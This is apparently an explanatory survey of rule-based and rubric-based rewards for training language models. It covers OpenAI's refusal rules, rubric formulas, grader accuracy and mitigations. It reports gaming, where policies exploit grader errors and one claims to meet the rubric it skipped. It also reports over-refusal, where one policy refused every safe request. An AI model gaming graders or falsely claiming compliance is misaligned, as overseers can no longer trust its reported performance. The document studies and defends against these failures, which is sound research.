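A grader receives the prompt, the answer, a description of the policies and some worked examples, and replies "yes" or "no" to each proposition. The reward uses the probability of "yes" rather than the reply, so a doubtful case counts for less than a clear one. The team chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it identified disallowed content more precisely. On a small hand-labelled set, the largest version judged about 94% of propositions correctly, and smaller ones did much worse.

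The team also grouped the propositions into five classes that apply to every response type:

1. *Ideal* answers have the desired behaviour and no faults.
2. *Minimum acceptable style* covers answers with the desired behaviour but some flaws in style.
3. *Unacceptable* answers behave wrongly but are logical and free of disallowed content.
4. *Illogical* answers do not follow from the conversation.
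5. *Disallowed* answers contain prohibited content.

The team calculated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescaled the results so that the five classes summed to one. In an invented example, the grader gives 95% to the apology, 90% to the statement of inability and 80% to the absence of extra content. The product is about 68%, so moderate doubts about several parts of a refusal add up to considerable doubt about whether it is ideal.

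The proposition probabilities and the five class probabilities are the features, written $\phi_i$. There are 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a preference reward model, and the sum is the rule-based part. The preference model is "helpful-only", meaning that annotators ranked its training answers only by helpfulness and none of the prompts asked for anything unsafe. It therefore had no examples of how to compare a refusal with instructions for making a bomb. When the team plotted the model's scores for requests that called for a hard refusal, the scores of good refusals, bad refusals and disallowed answers overlapped almost entirely.

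#### Fitting the weights

The weights $w_i$ determine how strongly each feature raises or lowers the reward. The team fitted them to artificial comparisons rather than human rankings. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers with specified traits. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, the four were one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals (judgemental or illogical, for example) and one answer with the disallowed content. Automatic filters checked that each answer had the intended traits, and the correct ranking followed from the policies.

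For every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the fitting procedure applies a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_a,y_b)\in\mathcal{D}} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Otherwise, the loss is the number of additional points the better answer would need to reach that lead.

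An example with invented numbers shows how the rules can overturn the preference model's ranking. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the helpful-only model scores working malware at 1.5 and a clean refusal at 0.5. The refusal should score at least one point higher than the malware but scores one point lower, so the hinge loss is $1 + 1.5 - 0.5 = 2$. Suppose also that fitting produces weights of −2 for disallowed content, +1 for an apology and +1 for a statement of inability, and that the grader gives each of the three a probability of either 0 or 1.

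| Answer | Helpful-only score | Rule-based part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Clean refusal | 0.5 | +2 | 2.5 |

The refusal now scores three points higher, so the loss is $\max(0, 1 - 0.5 - 2.5) = 0$. If the grader had assigned only a 60% probability that the first answer contained disallowed content, the penalty would have fallen to 1.2 and the malware answer would have scored 0.3.

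These weights are larger than this pair requires. Halving them would bring the totals to 0.5 and 1.5, and the loss would still be zero. Widening a sufficient lead does not lower the hinge loss, and the team added a mild penalty on large weights. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of enforcing safety preferences without changing the total more than necessary, so that the preference model can still reward qualities such as good writing. In practice, one small set of weights has to order thousands of pairs, so some leads are larger than necessary and others are too small.

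Because there are few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough to keep the rate of ranking errors low. A developer who changes a rule can refit the weights and check the new ranking before running reinforcement learning. The team also tried setting the weights by hand, but this generally led to more over-refusal, where the model refuses requests it should have answered.

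### Safer than one baseline and less cautious than another

Mu and colleagues compared three policies roughly the size of GPT-4 but trained on much less varied data. They trained the first on helpfulness data alone. For the second, they added safety answers that experienced annotators had rated from 1 to 7 under detailed instructions. For the third, they first fine-tuned the policy on the ideal artificial answers, then used the rule-based reward.

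The human evaluation used prompts from two sources. A moderation model selected prompts that looked unsafe from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The other 198 were safe prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

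| Policy | Safe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is low if either of them is low. The rule-based policy had the highest F1, because the policy trained on human safety data refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. In one of the paper's examples, the policy trained on human data apologised and declined when asked how to steal a base in baseball, whereas the other two policies explained the tactics.

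The lead over the helpful-only policy is much less convincing, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The evaluators classed only 70 of the prompts as calling for a hard refusal, so a few different answers could have removed most of the difference in safety.

A larger automatic test on 790 unsafe WildChat prompts shows the rules' effect more clearly. The share of safe answers was 69.3% for the helpful-only policy, 96.0% for the rule-based one and 99.8% for the one trained on human data. These figures come from the grader's own propositions, so they may share errors with the training reward, but two other classifiers ranked the policies in the same order. The rules prevented most of the unsafe answers, but about one answer in 25 was still unsafe, compared with about one in 500 for the policy trained on human data. F1 obscures the importance of this difference because it gives safety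 and willingness to answer similar weight. A developer who considers malware far worse than an unnecessary refusal might reasonably choose the more cautious policy, the one trained on human data.

That policy answered 95.5% of XSTest's deliberately misleading but safe questions, compared with 84.7% in the human evaluation. Most of the requests it refused unnecessarily were therefore probably real WildChat requests that a moderation model had flagged but people considered acceptable.

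#### Where the improvement came from

Experiments on smaller policies help separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the training. Fine-tuning on the ideal answers and then training without the rules improved safety moderately, so the ideal answers account for part of the effect. Training with the rules but without the ideal answers produced a safe policy, but it over-refused more. When the team used only the rules to score responses to safety-related prompts, without the preference model, over-refusals increased slightly.

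Rules could also correct an overcautious reward model. When the team added the rule-based part to the reward model trained on human safety data, the resulting policy's over-refusal rate was 16 points lower. A developer with an outdated or badly balanced reward model may therefore be able to compensate for some of its faults without collecting new comparisons.

Some of the remaining unsafe answers may come from applying the wrong rules to a prompt. During training, an automatic classifier decided whether each request called for a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance, and people agreed with only 85% of its "comply" labels. If the classifier labels a dangerous request "comply", the reward applies the compliance rules and can penalise a correct refusal, even if the grader judges every proposition accurately. Mu and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed.

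The evaluation also did not measure whether users found a one-line refusal more helpful than one with an explanation, and using more prompts would not fix this. The evaluators knew both policies well and applied them when judging the answers, so they could tell whether a reply complied with OpenAI's rules.

### How unbalanced data produced a model that refused everything

The human-data policy in these results was the team's second attempt. The first policy refused every safe request in the evaluation set. It also received a perfect safety score, because its refusals contained no disallowed content.

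Mu and colleagues traced the fault to the comparisons used to train the preference reward model. Annotators collected four answers to each prompt and were asked to make them diverse, but the instructions did not specify how often the answers to a safe request should include a bad refusal. Only about a third of the safe requests had one. As a result, refusals appeared in the training data as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones.

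A reward model can fit such data reasonably well by scoring refusals highly, without learning to tell safe requests from dangerous ones. On safe requests, the faulty model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. Refusing was an easy way to get a high reward, so the policy learned to refuse regardless of the request.

The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. A likely reason they did this much damage is that the other 99% contained no unsafe requests, so the model had little chance to learn when a refusal is wrong.

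To fix the data, the team replaced one of the weaker answers to every safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained the reward model. The new policy no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of safe requests in the human evaluation. Better-balanced data might have reduced that figure further, so the comparison doesn't show how well human feedback can work at its best.

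The annotators' instructions had stated the correct behaviour. The team lost this information when it converted the instructions into comparisons and trained a reward model to generalise from them. Constitutional AI has the same step. During training with OpenAI's method, if the policy refuses a request labelled as safe, the grader detects the refusal and the fitted weights immediately lower the reward. Balance still matters when fitting the weights, but developers can guarantee it by generating the artificial answers they need.

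The team found the imbalance only after a full run of reinforcement learning. With rule-based rewards, it could have corrected a faulty proposition by editing the grader's prompt, and the change would have applied to every later judgement.

### Rubrics written for one prompt

OpenAI's propositions work for refusals because most refusals resemble one another, but they are much less informative about ordinary answers. Only one of the 21 propositions mentions accuracy, and the grader must decide whether a whole response is "complete and accurate" without being told what the correct answer contains. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, and suggest leaving the quality of such responses to the preference model.

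A rubric deals with this by giving weighted criteria for a single prompt or kind of prompt. For a medical question, it can list the diagnosis a good answer must give and the dangerous advice it must avoid. The grader then has to check whether the answer makes a particular claim, which is easier than working out the right diagnosis itself.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train a policy on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. For each prompt, the model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, each of which had to make sense on its own. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

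The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimisation, as Yu and colleagues did for RewardAnything. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Judging every criterion separately takes 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt, so developers have a strong financial reason to use a cheap grader.

#### The reward formula

The general formula, which allows for negative weights, appears in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. Then

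$$R(x,y) = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\displaystyle\sum_{k} |w_k|}$$

A criterion with a positive weight describes something desirable, and an answer that contains it earns that weight. If the weight is negative, the criterion describes a fault, and the answer earns the weight's absolute value by avoiding it. Dividing the points earned by the total available keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

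Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual way to train models on mathematics and code, is a special case in which the rubric has one criterion, such as whether the final answer matches the known solution. A program can often check that criterion. Longer rubrics extend the approach to questions where several things matter and no program can check them.

An invented rubric for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets gives an answer 5 points for explaining that ibuprofen can make some of these tablets less effective, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist or doctor, and −4 for recommending a dose. The absolute values of these weights add up to 12.

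| Answer | Points earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the interaction and suggests a pharmacist | 5 + 3 + 4 | 1.00 |
| Explains the interaction and recommends a dose | 5 + 0 + 4 × 0 | 0.42 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 + 0 + 4 | 0.33 |

The refusal earns a third of the maximum just for avoiding the fault. This is harmless in itself, since group relative policy optimisation compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. The ranking matters more, because if the policy never produced the first answer, training would favour the dose recommendation over the refusal, even though the rubric's author included a criterion specifically to discourage recommending a dose.

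Dividing by the total also means that a fault lowers the reward less as the rubric grows. Recommending a dose takes away a third of the reward here. If someone added more desirable points until the weights came to 40, the same fault would take away only a tenth. A developer who wants a prohibition to have a constant effect therefore has to adjust its weight whenever the total changes.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, uses a stricter formula. It divides by the positive weights alone, and any confirmed pitfall removes all the credit an answer earned for its good points. Applied to the ibuprofen rubric, it would give the first answer 1 and the other two 0, so a partly useful answer with a dose would score no better than a refusal. The disadvantage is that an answer loses all its credit if even one pitfall is confirmed by mistake.

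#### The meaning of "met"

Negative criteria can be scored wrongly whatever the weights. If a criterion reads "recommends a dose" and the answer does not recommend one, a grader may mark the criterion "met" because the answer did the right thing. The formula would then count the answer as having recommended a dose.

This confusion can reverse a ranking. In the ibuprofen example, the good answer would lose its 4 points for avoidance and fall to 8 out of 12, while the answer with the dose would gain 4 points and rise to 9. Training would then encourage what the criterion was written to prevent, even though every score would look plausible.

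Developers avoid this in two ways. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps negative criteria, and its grading prompt specifies that "met" always means the described behaviour is present, even when it is undesirable. Gunjal and colleagues instead word each pitfall as something to achieve, such as "avoids misinformation", and give it a positive weight. *V-Rubrics* also uses positive wording, so a verdict of 1 always means compliance. With the same weights and accurate verdicts, a negative criterion and its positively worded equivalent produce identical rewards under the weighted formula. With positive wording, nobody needs to remember a criterion's sign, but the grader has to confirm that something is absent from the whole answer.

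The formula used by Mahmoud and colleagues allows negative weights, but all the weights in the rubrics they trained on were positive. Finding out whether a rubric actually penalises faults therefore requires reading its criteria as well as the formula.

#### Letting the grader do the weighing

Gunjal and colleagues also tried what they call implicit aggregation, in which the grader receives the complete rubric, with its labels of importance, and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of separate verdicts combined with fixed weights. This version did best overall in their experiments. They describe fixed weights as easier to control and interpret but sometimes brittle.

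A grader that scores an answer on all the criteria at once can allow for two criteria that overlap, or for one that is irrelevant to an unusual but correct answer, which a fixed sum of separate verdicts cannot do. But a single score, like Constitutional AI's preference score, doesn't show the reasons behind it. If an answer with a dangerous dose receives 7 out of 10, the developer cannot tell whether the grader missed the dose or judged that the explanation made up for it. Separate verdicts show which happened, so the developer can tell whether to improve the grader or give the dose criterion more weight.

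The criteria also have to fit the prompt. The team tested a fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correct information, on all prompts. This list did worse than the rubrics written for individual prompts because it did not cover what each question required or the mistakes models tended to make in answering it. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses rubrics for individual questions, to train a model that searches the web and writes long, cited answers. These rubrics change during training, so developers can add criteria for behaviour that appears only once the policy has begun to improve.

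### Which laboratories train this way

Several developers report using rubrics to train their commercial or openly released models, though they do not all calculate rewards the same way.

OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025) describes the training of a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and writes reports. Some training tasks had known answers, while more open-ended ones came with rubrics. A model that reasoned step by step graded the policy's responses against the answer or rubric. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model similarly, with programmed checks for reasoning and agent tasks and a separate rubric for each prompt in general tasks.

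In its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes using the model being trained as a critic of its own answers on tasks such as creative writing. The critic compares answers in pairs, using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics express the company's general values for its assistant, prescriptive rubrics are intended to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write others for particular situations. Moonshot keeps training the critic on tasks with checkable answers and hopes that the accuracy it learns there will carry over to more subjective judgements.

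The successor model uses such graders more widely. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying them to chat, coding, web search and the production of documents and other artefacts, often alongside a reward for verified success. The graders assess qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different tasks so that the policy cannot simply adapt to the weaknesses of one. The report's "rule-based outcome reward" is an automatic check of the result, such as whether a solution is correct, and has little to do with OpenAI's propositions.

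Google's practice is less clear. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 partly on feedback from a prompted model that grades answers, often by comparing them. Such a grader could follow written criteria or a general request to pick the better answer, so the report is not evidence that Google trained on rubrics.

Rubrics are also used for tasks with checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes mathematical training in which a rubric penalises unsound steps that happen to reach the right answer. A program that checked only the final answer would give such a solution full marks.

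The designs differ in how strictly the grader must follow the written criteria. In OpenAI's refusal method and the weighted formula, a developer can trace a score to particular verdicts and weights. Kimi K2's critic is less constrained, because it may weigh even a rubric that Moonshot designates as mandatory against what it learned in earlier training. If two answers satisfy the written criteria equally well, the critic could still prefer one for reasons that appear in no rubric.

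## When the grader misjudges whether a rule was met

A good rule with a sensible weight can still reward the wrong answers, because the reward depends on the grader's verdict. Suppose the rubric for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets awards points for suggesting a pharmacist. If the grader gives those points to an answer that only advises the user to be careful, the answer is rewarded for a suggestion it didn't make. In an ordinary test, this would be a small error in one score. In training, the policy writes many answers to each prompt and learns to produce more like those that scored well, so the error can spread.

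### Accuracy before training

The simplest check is to compare the grader's verdicts with human ones. For OpenAI's rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues labelled the propositions by hand for 518 artificial answers, then tested graders of four sizes on them:

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Propositions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68% |
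| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss. The largest grader's measured accuracy may be slightly too high, because the team also tuned the graders' prompts on this set. That accuracy is also for a single proposition, and the reward for a hard refusal uses 15. If errors were independent, even the largest grader would judge all 15 correctly for only about 37% of answers. A single error often matters little because the reward adds up many features, but the policy can exploit an error that always favours the same kind of answer.

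Mu and colleagues also trained medium-sized policies against graders of different sizes. As the grader grew, safety stayed about the same and over-refusal fell. The style of refusals was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle ones and good again with the largest. They suggest that small graders mostly encourage refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well but too often, while somewhat larger graders let it comply more but do not teach good style. A developer who measured only safety would have concluded that a small grader was good enough.

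Propositions about refusals are narrow, and developers also want graders that can apply principles about accuracy, tone or structure. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, RABench, from 50 principles held out of RewardAnything's training. Ten language models answered prompts while trying to follow a given principle. The four models that labelled RewardAnything's training data then ranked the answers by consensus. Two people checked each ranking, and the team kept the 1,002 that both accepted. The two checkers agreed on 89% of the rankings, but their Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.57.

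Random guessing would order half of RABench's pairs correctly. Three ordinary preference reward models ordered between 63.0% and 71.4% correctly. GPT-4.1, the best grader, got about one pair in six wrong, even though it had helped produce the labels. People checked those labels by approving finished rankings, which is a weaker check than ranking from scratch because they might have produced a different ranking themselves.

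A model can score well without applying the principle. On RABench's safety prompts, a preference reward model called FsfairX scored 82.6%, close to GPT-4.1's 83.8%. On code, FsfairX scored 64.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 82.4%. FsfairX probably did well on safety because the answers people generally prefer on those prompts are often the ones that follow the principle.

PrincipleBench, from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, uses labels that people supplied directly. Each of its 487 samples pairs an answer that meets a stated principle with one that does not. The seven principles include containing no incorrect information and avoiding repetition. The team kept a label only if three annotators agreed on it, which makes the labels reliable but removes the borderline cases on which a grader is most likely to fail. The Bradley-Terry model also nearly matched RLBFF's one-word model on this test, so the test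 separates principle-following from general preference poorly.

Both benchmarks test whether a model can tell which answer better follows a principle, but a rubric reward usually depends on whether the grader passes a single answer on a single criterion. The benchmarks also don't include answers from a policy that has learned, over hundreds of training steps, what a particular grader accepts.

### How errors grow during training

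Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens to a grader's errors under that pressure. They first compared candidate graders with the majority verdict of a reference panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The answers came from the policy before training, and the prompts covered medicine and science. The team then chose a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B:

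| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel | Undeserved credit | Missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns give shares of all verdicts. Missed credit unfairly lowers an answer's score, but the policy can often recover it by making the point more clearly. Undeserved credit is more dangerous because the policy can get it without improving. GPT-4o-mini is the cheaper grader and a realistic choice, since Gunjal and colleagues used it as the grader when training on their medical and science rubrics.

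The main experiment consisted of four training runs, one for each grader in each subject. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the settings were otherwise identical. Every 25 steps, the team collected answers to 300 test prompts per subject and had both the training grader and the panel judge them against the same rubrics. Any gap between the two rewards therefore came from the verdicts, not from the rules. (Rubrics that leave out something important are a separate fault, which Mahmoud and colleagues found even with the strong grader.)

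The team tracked the exploitation rate, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N^{(t)}_{i,k}\, J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If a policy earns new credits worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit that any panel member accepts does not count as exploitation.

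| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When most criteria are unmet, a fairly small error rate can make a large share of a grader's credits undeserved. This is how a grader that agrees with the panel on 83% of verdicts can start with 39% of its credits wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an untrained policy's answers deserve credit on 30 of 100 criteria. With its error rates in medicine, GPT-4o-mini would miss about 7 of those and wrongly credit about 10 others, so about 30% of its 33 credits would be undeserved.

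The policies trained against the weak grader improved at first. In medicine, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the weak-grader policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports the loss as a quarter, but its listed scores give a fifth. The strong-grader policy kept nearly all of its gain.

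Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher rewards from the panel, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can include criteria that became newly credited by chance. The policy's answers vary from sample to sample, so a borderline verdict may change even when the policy has learned nothing. Such changes could make up more of the new credit late in training, when there is less real progress. If chance alone caused the rise in the exploitation rate, the strong-grader runs would show a similar rise, and they do not. Still, the team could afford only one training run per setting, so small differences between the figures are weak evidence.

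#### Three kinds of undeserved credit

To find out why the graders gave undeserved credit, the team had GPT-5.4 describe the fault in each of 53,447 cases in one sentence. It grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error, which a smaller model then used to sort the cases. The examples below are invented and apply the three kinds to the ibuprofen question:

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
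|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Explains the interaction and suggests a pharmacist | Explains the interaction but suggests nobody |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the user should monitor their blood pressure | Recommends monitoring but gives no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can make some blood-pressure tablets less effective | Says that painkillers can interact with other medicines |

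Clearer instructions might not be enough to prevent these errors. The grading prompt already told graders to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, except for lists of examples. Yet the most common specific fault, at 32.9% of cases, was passing an answer that contained only one of two required elements. A developer could prevent this by splitting the criterion in two before training, but a grader could still assume a reason the answer didn't give or accept a vague statement.

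The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect basic limits of grading against rubrics rather than one model's flaws. They may be right, but part of the similarity could come from the method. GPT-5.4 was told to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each failure, which would make different failures look more alike.

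#### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no outside grader, the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can read the rubric.

The team puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each prompt. It then calculates how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

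$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(y) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(y)\big]$$

Both terms are average log-probabilities per token. If an answer averages −1.0 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being given the rubric.

In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training, at about the time the panel's reward peaked. The training reward did not indicate this peak. Stopping when the gap peaked, rather than when the training reward peaked, brought a modest benefit. With policies of three sizes trained on medical prompts, it lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the training reward's peak.

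The signal works only if the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. Otherwise, the policy is compared with a poor example. In this experiment, the panel gave the policy's answers in medicine between 0.75 and 0.83 when the policy could see the rubric, and at most 0.38 when it could not. The gap also does not identify which criterion the grader is misjudging, so a developer would still have to read answers to find the fault.

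### Planting a known fault in the grader

An ordinary grader has many faults at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. To study one at a time, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL, in which they add a fault deliberately:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

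$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score from a language model. A second grader sets $b$ to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature unrelated to the rubric, and to 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the sum, but the team records the two parts separately so it can see which one is growing.

They tested four features: particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy seldom produced these features there and so rarely received the bonus.

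The step at which hacking began varied greatly:

| Dataset and planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 0.5 means that the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer were half those in an unsuccessful one. Features that already accompanied good answers generally took hold sooner. The team attributes this to training reinforcing these features together with the good answers, so the policy produces them more often and earns the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but the result suggests that the most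 urgent faults to look for are preferences for things good answers often contain anyway, such as headings or a reassuring tone.

Once the policy had found the bonus, the feature usually spread quickly, but layout on VerInstruct spread slowly. This may be because the layout was harder to produce: when the team asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. In that run, changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the feature spread after hacking began.

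The planted preferences also damaged the policies' abilities. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, training on VerInstruct without a planted fault raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted fault but fell to 36.1 with self-praise. Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares answers, did not always show the damage. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 there, above the starting model (10.3) and the policy trained without a planted fault (8.5). The team suspects that Arena-Hard's grader shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

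CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, because the step at which hacking begins is known. The paper tests an agent that reads the training log and compares early answers with late ones to find that step. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the true start in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the shortcut emerged gradually. Monitors that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Hacking occurred in every run, so the comparison does not measure the false alarm rate.

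### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Self-praise also arises when nobody plants a preference for it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that earned high scores by announcing that it had met the rubric. The team was comparing two ways of preparing a policy for rubric training. In the conventional way, the policy first imitates finished answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. In the team's alternative, on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own answers while the larger model, which can also see the rubric, guides its choice of each word.

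Both policies then trained on science rubrics with Qwen3-32B as the grader. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers from the conventional method and 1.7% from the alternative. One task asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula in physics for how likely a system is to be in each state. The conventional policy's answer described a derivation as if it had already given one, called itself factual and clearly labelled, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received the full score of 1.000, while a competing answer that set out equations received 0.648.

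The team then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions not to give credit merely for claims of correctness or compliance:

| Preparation before rubric training | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating finished answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

More than half of the conventional policy's score therefore came from credit that the grader's instructions had failed to rule out. Qwen3-32B could withhold this credit when instructed to, so a larger grader was not the only possible fix. But the team wrote the new instruction after seeing the trick, and could search only for phrases it already knew about. A policy trained against the revised grader might learn a less obvious way to claim compliance.

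The conventional method does not always fail this badly. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a second grader, required it to quote evidence for each content criterion, and checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. With this setup, policies prepared by imitation trailed those prepared by distillation on the science test by only 1.4 points at one model size and 5.3 at another. Requiring quotations makes it harder for an answer to earn credit for missing content, though a grader can still quote a real sentence that does not satisfy the criterion. GPT-4o-mini was also the weak grader in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where it did particularly poorly on science.

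### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a grader's mistake more easily if the same mistake earns points at every step. Many large rubric collections repeat general criteria such as "well organised", so a policy that opens every answer with a neat summary may earn those points on thousands of prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) remove some criteria at random to try to make such shortcuts less reliable.

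At each training step, their method drops a fixed fraction of a rubric's criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

The new term $m_k$ is 1 if the method keeps criterion $k$ and 0 if it drops it. The method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, since comparing them would otherwise be meaningless, and makes a new random selection at the next step. This needs no extra grading, because the grader already judges the whole rubric in one call.

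Dropout does not correct the grader's verdicts or, averaged over many steps, change each criterion's relative influence. But when a criterion is dropped, an answer that leads only because of it loses that lead, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its lead. The team offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If two similar criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear 25% of the time when dropped independently, but 50% of the time when dropped as a block.

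Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies against GPT-4o-mini and tested them every 20 steps on outside benchmarks with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Policies trained in medicine faced the hard portion of HealthBench, and those trained in science faced ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives the stronger grader's average scores, in percent, late in training (steps 400 to 600):

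| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
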